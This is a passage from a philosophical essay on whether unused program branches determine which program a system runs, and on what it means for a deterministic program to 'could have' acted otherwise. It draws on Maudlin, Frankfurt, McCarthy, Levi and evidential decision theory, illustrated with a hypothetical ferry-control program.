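If unused transitions help determine which program a system is running, then which program it is running can depend on parts that do nothing during the run. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) describes a machine in which almost every part does nothing during the run.

Maudlin begins with a clockwork computer called Klara, which stores information in a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. For any starting pattern, we can work out in advance the order in which Klara will visit the troughs and what it will do to each. Maudlin rearranges the troughs in that order and builds a second machine, Olympia, with an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying them as Klara would have done. The arm makes the same movements whatever the troughs contain, so at this stage Olympia isn't running Klara's program.

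Maudlin then adds a float to each trough and chains it to a copy of Klara, which a wooden block holds still at the corresponding step. If a trough is not in the expected state, the float moves and pulls out the block, so the copy takes over and the arm stops. Olympia now responds correctly to every starting pattern, but the chains stay slack and none of the copies moves when the pattern is the expected one. A just-in-time compiler does something similar when it uses fast code for the expected case and keeps the full program in reserve.

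Finally, Maudlin puts a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without touching them. If the wooden block came out, the gears would now jam against the metal. Olympia can no longer handle unexpected patterns, but its run on the expected pattern is unchanged. Harry Frankfurt's examples about free will also use a standby device, which would interfere if a person were about to choose differently but never has to.

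In a simpler example, which Maudlin credits to Kevin Kelly, someone takes a pinball machine and removes a few pins that the ball never touches. The ball follows the same path as before, although removing the pins might change the path of a ball launched differently. Both examples support the premise that removing an unused part need not change any event in a run.

Maudlin uses Olympia to argue that running a program is not enough to produce consciousness. He thinks a toothache depends only on physical activity at the time. The pieces of metal don't change that activity, so they can't remove a toothache, but they do stop Olympia from running the program. For Maudlin, having a particular program just means having the right dispositions to respond in certain ways. His argument therefore assumes that unused transitions help to determine which program a system is running.

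Maudlin's conclusion about consciousness doesn't show that branches that are not run are irrelevant to the program. A conscious experience such as a toothache happens at a particular time, which gives him a reason to look only at what is happening then. Having a program is more like a lock fitting a certain key, which it can do even while the key is in a drawer.

Hardcastle replies in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. Applying this distinction to Olympia, we could say that the pieces of metal change which other patterns the machine can handle without changing its computation on the expected pattern.

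Maudlin also points out that the idle copies of Klara play no part in causing Olympia's output. This does apply to the ferry. The mooring instruction helps determine which program the computer has, but it doesn't help explain why the ferry sailed this morning.

### Removing unused transitions one at a time

In Maudlin's example, the pieces of metal disable all the idle machinery at once. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, removes unused transitions gradually. He starts with Alan Turing's example of a wheel that makes a third of a turn every second unless a brake is on. If we don't know whether the brake is on, each position of the wheel has two possible successors. If we know it is off, we know the wheel will cycle through positions 1, 2 and 3. Bishop describes this as a collapse of the structure in the machine's table. But the brake still works, so knowing that it is off only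 tells us which path the wheel will take.

Bishop then imagines a robot that experiences a red square, which stays in front of it throughout. He deletes a sequence of states that the robot doesn't enter at each point where its program could branch, until only one path is left. Each deletion produces a new robot that behaves exactly like the one before it. He finds it implausible that the experience of red would fade along the way, because each robot differs from the next only in a sequence that neither uses. He concludes that unused transitions make no difference to experience.

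We can do the same with the ferry program:

| Deleted so far | Calm morning | Storm morning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | sails | stays, with the lines tight |
| The instruction to open the valves | sails | stays, with the lines tight |
| The mooring instruction as well | sails | returns "stay", but the ferry drifts |
| The storm scores as well | sails | stops with an error |

None of these deletions makes any difference on a calm morning. Bishop has a point that it would be odd for an experience to disappear because someone deleted unused code. But deleting a ferry's instruction for mooring would, unsurprisingly, remove its ability to moor. So even if he is right about experience, it doesn't follow that the robots all have the same program.

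Bishop also considers a robot whose sensor is damaged, so that its memory always contains an image of a red square. Its program is unchanged, but like the robot with only one path left, it reports seeing red whatever is in front of it. He uses this case to argue that losing sensitivity to input doesn't by itself affect experience. But with a working sensor, the damaged robot could recognise other colours again, whereas the robot with one path would still report red. There is the same difference between a ferry whose input an engineer has wired to "calm" and one whose programmer has built "calm" into the code.

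Whether a system can respond to an input therefore depends on where we draw its boundary. Chalmers argues that people who can't receive any information through their senses still have the capacity to respond to inputs if we count, for example, signals reaching the visual cortex rather than light reaching the eyes. With its input wired to "calm", the ferry as a whole can't respond to a storm, but the computer on board would still return "stay" if it received "storm".

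### Running a program on only some inputs

Chalmers requires a system to have all of a program's transitions, so deleting even one reachable branch means the system no longer fully implements the program. This may seem too strict for a ferry that still operates correctly in calm weather.

In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein (2008) gives a less strict account, arguing that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. Idle structure is not required, so a system can carry out a program on some inputs even if it can't on others. Klein is defending computational theories of consciousness against arguments like Maudlin's, but his account also helps describe programs with missing branches. We could say that the ferry in the last row of the table carries out the original program on "calm" but not on "storm".

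The argument against unused branches is right that the mooring instruction isn't needed to run the ferry program on "calm". But we can't tell which program the ferry has by looking only at what happens on "calm". Another program could have the same calm scores but storm scores that make it scuttle the ferry in a storm. On a calm morning, both programs would go through exactly the same steps. They differ in what they would do in a storm, so we need the unused row to tell them apart.

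### Two ferries during a calm season

Suppose one ferry runs the original program and another runs the specialised program, "return sail". After a season of 90 calm mornings, their logs of weather and outputs are identical. If behaviour means the outputs that actually occurred, the two ferries behaved the same way.

However, the two programs had different capacities throughout the season. The original program could have returned "stay" for the input "storm", and the specialised program could not. An inspector could have discovered this on any of the 90 mornings by running a copy of each program ashore with the input "storm". The difference exists even if no storm ever comes, just as a lifeboat with a hole in it is defective even if nobody ever launches it.

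A more detailed log would also show that the original program compares three scores every morning and the specialised program compares none. But this isn't what makes their capacities differ, since deleting only the mooring instruction would remove a capacity without changing any step of a calm run.

One could object that a capacity isn't behaviour, because behaviour is something that happens. That is a reasonable use of the word, and it would mean that the two ferries behaved alike but had different capacities. It wouldn't mean that they had the same program, or that the original program had lost its storm row. The capacity to stay in harbour during a storm also doesn't show that the ferry could have stayed on a calm morning.

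## Whether a deterministic program could have chosen otherwise

Both sides expect the ferry to sail on a calm morning, but they disagree about whether it could have done otherwise. "Could" has at least four meanings here, and they lead to different answers for staying in harbour and for scuttling.

### Four readings of "could"

The *state reading* of "could have" holds fixed everything about the morning, including the program, its scores, the computer's memory and the input "calm". On this reading, the ferry could only have sailed, not stayed or scuttled.

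On the *input reading*, the program is fixed but the input can vary. The ferry could have stayed, because it would have in a storm, but it could not have scuttled itself, because no acceptable input leads to that.

The *score reading* keeps the input at "calm" and lets the scores vary. The ferry would have stayed if staying had scored 12, and it would have sunk itself if scuttling had scored 20, so on this reading it could have done either. But with either score, it would have been running a different program with a different function.

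On the *search reading*, a program could have taken any action that it treats as available while computing its output. The ferry program scores all three actions every morning, so in this sense it could have stayed or scuttled.

| Reading | What may vary | Could the ferry have stayed? | Could it have scuttled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | nothing | no | no |
| Input | the weather report | yes | no |
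| Score | the scores | yes, with a different program | yes, with a different program |
| Search | the action under consideration | yes | yes |

The answers also depend on the program. The short program has the same storm row, so on the input reading it could have stayed. On the search reading it could only have sailed, because it has no list of actions. The specialised program, "return sail", could not have stayed on either reading.

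The two positions from the calm coast therefore use different readings. The storm row supports "could have stayed" on the input reading, and the calm morning supports "could not have stayed" on the state reading.

Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) describe the same split in the debate over free will. Incompatibilists say that acting freely requires that one could have done otherwise. They define determinism as the claim that only one future is ever physically possible, and conclude that nobody in a deterministic world acts freely. This is the state reading, and the classical reply is to treat "could have done otherwise" as a conditional, meaning that the person would have done otherwise if some condition had been different.

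The input and score readings are both conditionals of this kind. "I would have stayed if I had wanted to" sets a condition on the speaker's wants, and the closest thing the ferry program has to wants is its scores. But a program with different scores is a different program, whereas a person who had wanted something else that morning would still have been the same person. This reply therefore works less well for the ferry program than for the ferry's captain.

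One could object that the scores are only data. If the company let the captain type them in each morning, they would be inputs, and the program would accept some input that leads to scuttling. On the input reading, the ferry could then have scuttled, and the valve instruction would be an unexercised branch instead of a dead one. So the line between the two readings depends on which inputs the program accepts.

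### Reachable states in a plan

Yudkowsky explains the search reading in *Possibility and Could-ness* by describing a simple planning program. The program starts with a description of how things are, a goal and a set of actions. It labels each state it finds a way to reach "reachable". If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley reachable too. When the goal gets the label, the program has a plan.

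The program has to start by labeling its own actions as reachable, or it would have no plans to search through. Every other label depends on these. For example, if it can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, then it can break the window.

Yudkowsky suggests that human brains contain a planner of this sort, and that the label feels from the inside like being able to do something. The planner also has a label for states it has ruled out. People take determinism to mean that every action but one has this second label, which seems to contradict their feeling that several actions are open to them. He thinks the contradiction disappears once we see that the labels belong to the planner's picture of the world. He asks what arrangement of particles would make it true that there are three apples on a table but could have been four, and expects the reader to have trouble finding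 one.

He advises replacing "I could achieve X" with "I could reach X by doing Y, if I wanted". A person who would never jump off a cliff could still jump if he wanted to, even though it is physically impossible that he will. Similarly, the ferry program can list scuttling as available every morning even if it is impossible for it ever to return "scuttle".

The account shows that the state and search readings are compatible, but not which one a person means. For example, passengers who ask whether the ferry could have sunk itself are probably worried about the hull, so an answer about labels in a planner would not satisfy them.

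Yudkowsky also warns that "could" sometimes means only that something has at least a small probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time." The word has a different sense in "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to." The two are easy to confuse because an agent that is still evaluating an action usually gives some probability to taking it. On the calm coast, the program could scuttle only in the second sense, because scuttling is on its list but has probability zero. Some theories of choice can't assign an expected value to an action with probability zero.

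### Cutting the output line

A program's list of available actions can be wrong. If a programmer added "fly" to the list, the search reading would imply that the ferry could fly. We need some way to check the list against what the ferry can do in the harbour.

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000), writing about free will for robots, proposes a test for what a part of a system can do. We replace the part's output with signals of our own. If some sequence of signals would produce a result, the part can produce it, regardless of what it will actually do.

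McCarthy illustrates this with three small machines, A, B and C. Each holds a number that starts at 0. At every step, B's number grows by the signal from A plus twice the signal from C. A starts by sending 2 and C by sending 0, so B's number goes straight from 0 to 2. The number never goes down, so it will never be 1. But if we cut A's line and send 1 instead, B's number becomes 1. So A can make B's number 1 but won't, while C can't, because A's signal alone takes the number past 1.

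On the ferry, we could cut the connection between choosing an action and carrying it out, then enter an action ourselves. If we enter "stay", the mooring lines tighten. If we enter "scuttle", the valves open. If we enter "fly", nothing happens. So on a calm morning the ferry can stay or scuttle, but it can't fly. By the same test, the short program can't scuttle, because it has no instruction about valves.

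The result depends on where we cut. If we cut further out, at the wires from the computer to the valves, the right signals would sink the ferry under either program. McCarthy applies a series of cuts to a person. If we cut at the joints, a person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would do it. If we cut at the nerves, he can't, because his muscles aren't strong enough, but he can ride a unicycle even if he never learned how. If we cut further in, at an imaginary organ that makes decisions, he can't dial the president's private number, because he doesn't know it.

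Continuing inwards leads to the state reading of "can", in which a person can do only what he actually does. McCarthy considers this sense superfluous. That seems right for a program that is still choosing, because it can't use this sense until it has finished. But an engineer tracing how a wrong score led to a wrong output wants to know what the program had to return in exactly that state. McCarthy advises against looking for a single best sense of "can".

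McAllester (2005), in *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?*, says that a computer "could" make a certain move if we mean that the move is legal. In this sense, the program has options even though it selects its move deterministically. A commenter replies that by this definition a thrown rock also has free will, because it had the "option" of travelling in another direction.

A rock has no equivalent of the rules of chess, so we would have to make up its options. But the commenter has found a weakness, because legal moves depend on the position of the pieces and not on what happens inside the player. A program that always plays the first legal move it finds therefore has as many options as one that studies them all. To distinguish the two programs, we have to look at how each selects its move.

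### Programs that compare alternatives

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, bases his definition on this difference. A system has simple deterministic free will if it works out what each of several actions would lead to and then does the one whose result it prefers. With two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, in a situation *s*, the choice is

Choose(*a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the agent prefers Result(*a*₁, *s*) to Result(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise.

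Result gives the outcome of each action but doesn't determine which action will occur, so McCarthy calls that part of the theory non-deterministic. Adding Choose makes the whole theory deterministic. In his example, John is greedy, and one action would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million. It follows that John takes the first action, but deriving this also requires the outcome of the second.

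The ferry program has the same two parts. Its table scores every action in calm weather without specifying which one will happen, and the instruction to return the highest score determines that. The short program has only the rule linking weather to action. By McCarthy's definition, the ferry program has simple deterministic free will and the short program does not. He makes the same point about noughts and crosses, where a program that looked up every position in a table could play exactly like one that compares moves, but would not have free will in his sense.

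Since behaviour alone may not reveal the difference, he suggests an experiment. An ape moves a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles, which have 64 possible arrangements, and lands near either the ape or a rival. If an ape that had practised on 32 arrangements could win the prize in the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it was predicting the bounces. Such a test wouldn't help with the two ferry programs, because they have only two inputs, which a rule can easily cover.

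Some programs discard bad actions before comparing the rest. A ferry program might discard any action that sinks the ship and score only sailing and staying. On the search reading, it could then no longer scuttle the ship, even if it still contained the instruction to open the valves. McCarthy notes that people seem to contradict themselves about such discarded actions, saying that they could do something but really can't.

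These definitions describe the comparison but don't explain what it is useful for. Salamon takes up that question in *Decision theory: Why we need to reduce "could", "would", "should"*. She defines a could/would/should algorithm as one that considers a list of alternatives, estimates the payoff it would get from taking each one, and takes the one with the highest estimate. She then sets out a four-part puzzle.

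Such algorithms are common, which suggests that they are useful. People use something like them, as do some animals, game-playing programs and scheduling software. A deterministic system goes through only one sequence of movements, so we can't explain the usefulness as many people would, by imagining that several options are physically open to a chooser and that careful thought secures the best one. We call some of the movements "examining alternatives" and others "taking an action", but it isn't clear why a system with the first kind should do better than one without.

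The two other pieces concern the estimates. Anyone can write an algorithm with an invented list of actions and invented payoffs, so the estimates that people and chess programs use must have some property that makes them helpful. Salamon says it isn't clear what that property is. It is also hard to say what the estimates are about, because if the system will certainly take one action, its taking another is impossible. To estimate what would happen if it did, the system has to combine that supposition with the rest of what it knows, without concluding that the laws of physics would have failed.

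Readers of the post offered partial answers. One answered the suspicion that comparing options has no effect by pointing out that the comparison is part of the deterministic process that produces the action. A system that skipped this step would be a different system and might act worse.

Another reader distinguished an action's true payoff from a model's estimate of it. Finding the true payoff requires taking the action, but one can run a model for every action on the list. The ferry program looks up the 4, so it doesn't have to stay in harbour to find it. McCarthy takes a similar view of Result, which for him describes an approximate situation rather than a complete state of the world. An approximate description of the ferry staying in harbour can leave out the program that makes it sail, so it need not contain a contradiction.

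This makes the impossibility less alarming, but somebody still has to decide what the model should leave out. The ferry's programmer made that decision by writing the table. A program that had to build its own model would need a rule for what to leave out, and Salamon later compared three places where one could make the change.

### Pebbles, tables and the best action

Other readers questioned whether the class of could/would/should algorithms has clear limits. One argued that it does not, because we can describe even a falling pebble as considering every path, assigning a payoff of zero to those that would break the laws of physics, and taking the one that remains. If that counts as choosing, everything is a could/would/should algorithm.

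A second reader answered that a system qualifies only if a physical process inside it represents the alternative paths and their payoffs. We have evidence of such a process in chess computers and increasingly in human brains, but none in pebbles. The first reader accepted this, provided someone specifies which observations would count as evidence, and thought Salamon should concentrate on specifying them.

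The exchange resembles the one over Putnam's rock, where an observer supplied all the labels. The relevant evidence in the ferry program is that an inspector could find the score for staying in calm weather in the computer's memory, change it to 12, and watch the ferry stay in harbour. An inspector could not make a comparable change in a pebble.

The same critic also described a chess machine that picks its moves from the layout of the board without comparing possible moves. It follows rules such as moving a knight to a certain square when a bishop stands on another. For the machine to play well, some earlier process must have found which moves suit which layouts, and the rules are a compressed record of the results. The critic thought evolution might have given people many of their habits in this way.

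So the comparison may happen before the program runs, as it did for the short ferry program, which helps with the puzzle about usefulness. Somebody can compare the actions once and store the answers if there are only a few possible inputs, but if there are too many to prepare for, the program needs a way to produce answers as it meets them. When someone asked why anyone would build such algorithms instead of look-up tables, a commenter on *Decision theory an outline of some upcoming posts* described an agent as a highly compressed representation.

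Another objection is that the program can't be comparing alternatives. If a program always takes the best action, then only that action can occur, so checking whether an action is best amounts to checking whether it is possible.

For the ferry in calm weather, both tests pick out sailing, but they can give different answers. Suppose staying also scored 10 and the program broke ties by taking the action listed first, which was sailing. Sailing and staying would both be best, but on the state reading only sailing would be possible.

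Even without ties, the program can't choose by checking which action is possible instead of comparing scores. It sails because sailing scores highest, and on the state reading it can find out that sailing is possible only by comparing the scores. Another comment on the post shows what would happen if a program skipped the comparison. A calculator that returned "whatever I return for 2 + 2" would be correct whatever it displayed. Similarly, if a ferry program returned whatever action it predicted it would return, its prediction would be correct even if it sank the ferry.

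### Exact replays and similar mornings

Philosophers often ask whether someone could have done otherwise because they want to know whether that person deserves praise or blame. According to the essay *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, students in the 1960s usually learned that acting freely means acting when one could have done otherwise.

Dennett (1984), in *I Could Not Have Done Otherwise So What?*, argues that the state reading has no bearing on responsibility. Circumstances never recur exactly, so nobody can check what a person would do in the same ones again. When we ask whether someone could have done otherwise, we usually want to know how they behave in similar circumstances, because this tells us about their character and what to expect from them. When Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other, he was not trying to avoid responsibility.

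In a teaching handout on the paper, Novy (2008) contrasts this metaphysical sense of "could" with "local fatalism", which does matter to praise and blame. A situation is locally fatalistic if the outcome would be the same whatever the person decided. The ferry's situation would be locally fatalistic if a strong current were carrying it out of the harbour, because it would leave even if the program returned "stay". Determinism alone doesn't make a situation locally fatalistic. On a calm morning, the ferry leaves because the program returns "sail". One reader of *Possibility and Could-ness* compares giving up on deliberation to thinking that the wrong program is as good as the right one because both will produce some output.

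Suppose the ferry sails on a calm morning and runs onto a sandbank. An inspector could replay the morning with the same program, memory and input, but the program would return "sail" every time, which adds nothing to what the ship's log already records. To learn whether the ferry is safe to keep using, the inspector has to vary something, for example by entering "storm". Dennett's argument therefore makes the branch the program didn't take more important than the exact replay, but it gives no reason to say that, on the state reading, the ferry could have stayed in port that morning.

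It may even make the dead branch important, depending on how different a morning can be and still count as similar. No acceptable input leads to the valve instruction, but a typing error could. If a programmer updating the table left out the minus sign before the 100, scuttling would score highest in any weather.

### Removing an alternative

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, also denies that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, but for another reason. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black watches Jones and will step in, perhaps with a threat, a potion or hypnosis, if he sees Jones is about to decide on something else. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

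In Frankfurt's example, Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it. Frankfurt thinks Jones is still as responsible as he would have been without Black, because we could have "subtracted" Black's presence without affecting what happened or why.

A ferry company could arrange something similar by fitting a switch that changes any output of "stay" to "sail". On a calm morning, the switch would do nothing, because the program would compare its scores and return "sail" anyway. In a storm, the ferry would now sail too, so the switch has removed an alternative without changing the calm run or its explanation.

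Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, objects that such stories often leave the person an alternative. A "conditional intervener", in her terms, acts only when the person begins to choose or do the wrong thing, so the person can still begin. A "counterfactual intervener" acts earlier, on a sign, such as a blush, that the person is going to choose wrongly. Vihvelin argues that no story with a conditional intervener can refute the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. She thinks the other stories fail too, and reports that philosophers were still divided after more than thirty years.

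The company's switch is a conditional intervener, because the program can still return "stay" in a storm, even though the ferry then sails anyway. To prevent that output, the company would need a device that detected an approaching storm and changed the reading to "calm" before it reached the program. Neither device would change the program's function.

Frankfurt's argument, like Maudlin's idle machinery, supports only the claim that branches that are not run don't help to explain the calm run. Those branches can still be part of the program, just as Black still has power over Jones while Black does nothing.

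The argument doesn't carry over to the options the program rejects. If we deleted the calm score for staying, the ferry would still sail, but the run would be different, because the program would no longer compare 10 with 4. The 4 is part of the reason the program returned "sail", even though the ferry was never going to stay in harbour.

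## Whether an option of probability zero is an option

A ferry program without a ready-made table of scores has to calculate the value of staying. The best-known formula for this divides by the probability that the ferry stays, which is zero on a calm morning, so the value is undefined. One could take this to show that staying was never an option.

### The division by zero

In decision theory, the utility of an outcome is a number for how good it is, like the ferry program's scores. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in the 1960s, uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes the action. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, gives a formula that amounts to this:

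EU(*a*) = the sum of U(*o*) × P(*o* given *a*) over all outcomes *o*.

The conditional probability is a ratio, as it was for "stay" given a storm:

P(*o* given *a*) = P(*o* and *a*) ÷ P(*a*).

One version of the ferry stays in harbour for maintenance on one calm morning in ten. Whenever it stays, the mooring lines hold and the outcome is worth 4. The probability that it stays and the lines hold is therefore 0.1, the same as the probability that it stays. Since 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1, staying has an expected utility of 1 × 4 = 4. The original program never stays on a calm morning, so the same calculation requires dividing 0 by 0, which is undefined.

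The argument against staying is then as follows:

1. An action is an option for a program only if the program can compare its value with the values of other actions.
2. The value of an action is its expected utility given that the program takes it.
3. Calculating that figure means dividing by the probability that the program takes the action.
4. On a calm morning, the probability that the program stays is zero.
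5. So staying has no value to compare, and it is not an option.

Soares and Fallenstein describe the same division by zero for any deterministic agent. An accurate enough description of the agent and its surroundings gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take. But they treat this as a fault in evidential decision theory, which fails to identify the best action, rather than as a discovery about which actions are options.

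The safer conclusion is that a useful rule for choosing needs values even for actions that the program is certain not to take. If a program ignored every action without a defined value, the only action left would be the one it was certain to take. It would then be no better than a program that returns whatever action it predicts it will take, even if that action is disastrous.

### Whose probability is zero

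The argument leaves open whose probability it uses. One candidate is how often the ferry stays. On the coast without storms it never stays, so the calculation would divide by zero. On a coast with storms on one morning in ten, it stays on one morning in ten. The division then works, but all of those mornings are stormy, so the result is the value of staying in a storm. The mistake doesn't show in the ferry program's table because staying scores 4 in either kind of weather. If staying scored 7 in a storm and still scored 4 in calm weather, the calculation would give 7 for staying, which would be wrong for a calm morning.

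Another candidate is the probability that a well-informed observer would assign. An engineer who has read the code and seen "calm" on the screen can be certain that the ferry will sail. She can safely assign a probability of zero to its staying, because she only wants to predict what the ferry will do.

A probability of zero becomes a problem when an agent must use the same probabilities to evaluate its actions. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, divides an agent into an epistemic system, which calculates probabilities, and a decision system, which selects the action. The epistemic system compares the rewards it expects given each possible decision, and it can't do this if it is certain which decision will be made. Hoang therefore requires it to give every possible decision a probability above zero. He thinks this is realistic because the decision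 system may change slightly between being inspected and producing its answer.

Evidential decision theory is meant to guide the agent, so it uses the agent's own probabilities during deliberation. Whether staying has probability zero therefore depends on what information the program has about itself before it finishes choosing.

### Uncertainty before the decision

Perhaps a program that is still comparing actions has not yet worked out which one it will take. Yudkowsky's remark that an agent usually gives some probability to an action it is still evaluating suggests this reply. When the ferry program has read "calm" but not yet compared the scores, it has not ruled out staying. By the time that probability falls to zero, the program no longer needs the value of staying.

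This describes the ferry's captain well enough. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a claim that would support it, that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about an agent that uses no randomness. But some cases can still be easy to predict, including the ferry program. Anyone with a copy of its table can see within seconds that the ferry will sail.

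The reply also conflicts with ordinary probability theory, which gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what one is certain of. If the program is certain of its own code, its scores and its input, it must give probability 1 to sailing before it has compared anything. To describe a program that is uncertain about the result of its own calculation, we need a different theory, such as logical induction, which gives probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has worked out yet. According to *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a forum post, logical induction supplies the probabilities, but the old problem comes back once an action's probability becomes negligible. That can happen too early, for instance if a program proves what it will do before it has finished comparing.

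### A small probability for every action

If the program becomes certain too soon, we could keep it uncertain by giving every action a small probability *e*, so that no calculation divides by zero. Soares and Fallenstein mention this remedy but call it unsatisfactory, and asking what would make the ferry stay shows why.

Suppose the ferry stays on a calm morning only when its computer has a fault, which happens with probability *e*. Nine in ten of these faults also flood the deck, which lowers the value of staying from 4 to −20.

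| Chance of a fault, *e* | Chance that the ferry stays and floods | Chance of a flood given that it stays | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | −17.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.9 | −17.6 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | 0.9 | −17.6 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The value is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 4 = −17.6 for every *e* above zero, because *e* appears in both the numerator and denominator and cancels. Making *e* smaller therefore doesn't bring the value any closer to 4, the value of keeping a working ferry in harbour.

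Deciding to stay would not flood the ferry's deck, so −17.6 is the wrong value for judging whether staying is a good idea. A defender of evidential decision theory could say that the value is correct, since a ferry that stayed would probably have a flooded deck. The defender would be right about the deck, and an insurer who heard that the ferry had stayed should expect a claim, but the program is evaluating the effects of deciding to stay.

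With sailing worth 10, the error makes no difference, because sailing beats both 4 and −17.6. If fares fall and sailing is worth only 2, the program ought to stay, but it calculates −17.6 for staying and sails. As long as it keeps sailing, only faults will keep it in harbour, and the calculation from its records will keep giving −17.6. The calculation is supposed to evaluate the program's habit, but its result depends on that habit. If the program had been in the habit of staying, almost all its mornings in harbour would have been free of faults, the same calculation would have given a value close to 4, and the program would have gone on staying.

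Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case, in which an agent will almost certainly take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disturb its circuits. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset, so evidential decision theory may rank the best action below the poor one. They see the underlying problem as the possible correlation between an action and whatever might have caused it, rather than the fact that some values are undefined.

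We can reduce that correlation by choosing a harmless cause. Suppose the program deliberately stays on one calm morning in 100, picked at random, and faults occur on one in 10,000. Then a fault causes only about one stay in 101, so the chance of a flood given that the ferry stays is about 0.9%, and the value of staying is about 3.8. If the random stays were as rare as the faults, the chance of a flood would be 45% and the value −6.8. So a forced probability gives roughly the right answer only if harmless randomness causes nearly all the cases.

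Programmers call this kind of random trial "exploration". Its drawback is that the program must sometimes take actions it predicts will be bad. To get a value for scuttling, the ferry would have to open its valves now and then. If it did so on one morning in 1,000, it would sink in less than three years on average.

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a further difficulty. In its model, an agent states what it expects to follow from each action. It usually takes the action with the highest expected utility, but occasionally a random process picks the action instead. The agent also receives an observation that can reveal whether the pick will be random. If the agent ignores the observation, every action has a positive probability and the ratio is defined, but the agent loses any other information the observation contained. If it uses the observation, it usually learns that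 the pick will not be random, and the actions it would not choose have probability zero again.

In the comments on the post, one reader calls exploration "a hack" and says that the natural uncertainty of an agent that hasn't finished thinking should be enough. Another asks why, then, exploration is part of almost every method for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn by experience which of several slot machines pays best. Exploration helps there because the gambler plays many rounds and can use what the early ones reveal, whereas in a single decision it would serve only to keep an option's probability from being zero. In a third comment, a reader agrees that exploration is a hack but is content to rely on it for now.

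The comparison with the gambler seems to support only some uses of exploration. A ferry company that tries a new route once a month learns something about the route, but it learns very little about the value of staying in harbour from mornings when the computer broke down.

Hoang proves that positive probabilities don't guarantee a good choice even without faults. In one case, an agent chooses one of three closed boxes, and a predictor knows what probability the agent's epistemic system gives to each choice. The predictor puts a prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/3. Such a box exists because three probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be greater than 1/3. The epistemic system can work out where the prize is, but it must give a probability of at least 2/3 to the agent choosing an empty box. If it raised the probability of the winning box above 1/3, the predictor would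 put the prize in a different box.

### Agents without probabilities for their own acts

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi avoid the probability of zero by saying that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to its own options. On this view, staying has no probability, not even zero. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* names James Joyce and Alan Hájek as opponents of the idea.

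In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two theses about an agent who is making a choice. The weak thesis is that the agent does not give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi defend, is that the agent gives its options no probabilities at all. The weak thesis would be enough to prevent the division by zero.

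Spohn's argument concerns bets. A standard measure of the probability someone gives an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet on it. If they consider 45 a fair price for a bet that pays 100, they give the event a probability of 0.45. This measure fails if the bettor controls the event. Suppose sailing is worth 10 to the ferry's captain, staying is worth 4, and he is certain that he will do whatever is best for him. A bet on staying is then worth taking if its net gain is more than 6, because staying and collecting the winnings would beat sailing. He would pay 92 for a bet that pays 100, but not 5 for one that pays 10. By this measure, he thinks staying is both at least 92% likely and less than 50% likely.

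As Rabinowicz notes, one could reply that probabilities need not show up in bets so directly. The captain's bets show what he would do if somebody paid him, which may differ from what he expects to do without the payment.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from the purpose of a theory of choice. Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b*, and somebody offers it a bet that pays if it chooses *a*. The agent can make sure it wins by choosing *a*, so it should be willing to pay any price up to the prize. If its betting prices measure its probabilities, it must be certain that it will choose *a*. But then *b* is no longer a serious possibility, and *a* is the only option. The same would be true of every choice, so only the best actions would count as options, and a theory of choice would have nothing to rule out.

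Someone who denies that the ferry could have stayed might accept all of this. Levi instead takes the result as a reason to reject the probabilities, because he assumes that principles of choice must sometimes exclude an available action. He claims only that probabilities for its own options are useless to an agent while it deliberates, not that having them makes the agent incoherent.

Levi also denies that probability zero is enough to rule out an option, since an action with probability zero may still be possible. In his version of the weak thesis, such an action can be an option if the agent still regards it as a serious possibility. The output for a wind speed of exactly 20 knots would therefore still count as an option, but staying would not if the program was certain of its own code and input.

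Rabinowicz objects to Levi's use of bets. If a bet on *a* costs as much as it pays, the agent gains nothing by winning and loses its money if it chooses *b*, so the slightest doubt about what it will do is a reason to refuse. An agent willing to take the bet and choose *a* together may therefore be unwilling to take the bet alone. Levi replies that a deliberating agent controls both the bet and the action, so it has no reason for such doubt, and that an agent that can't guarantee the action isn't deliberating about it.

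Giving up these probabilities has drawbacks. Yesterday the captain may have read his log and concluded that he was 90% likely to sail today. This morning he still has the log and remembers the calculation, but he is supposed to have no probability for sailing. Rabinowicz suggests that a defender of this view could divide the mind into parts, so that the captain keeps the prediction among his beliefs but doesn't use it when choosing.

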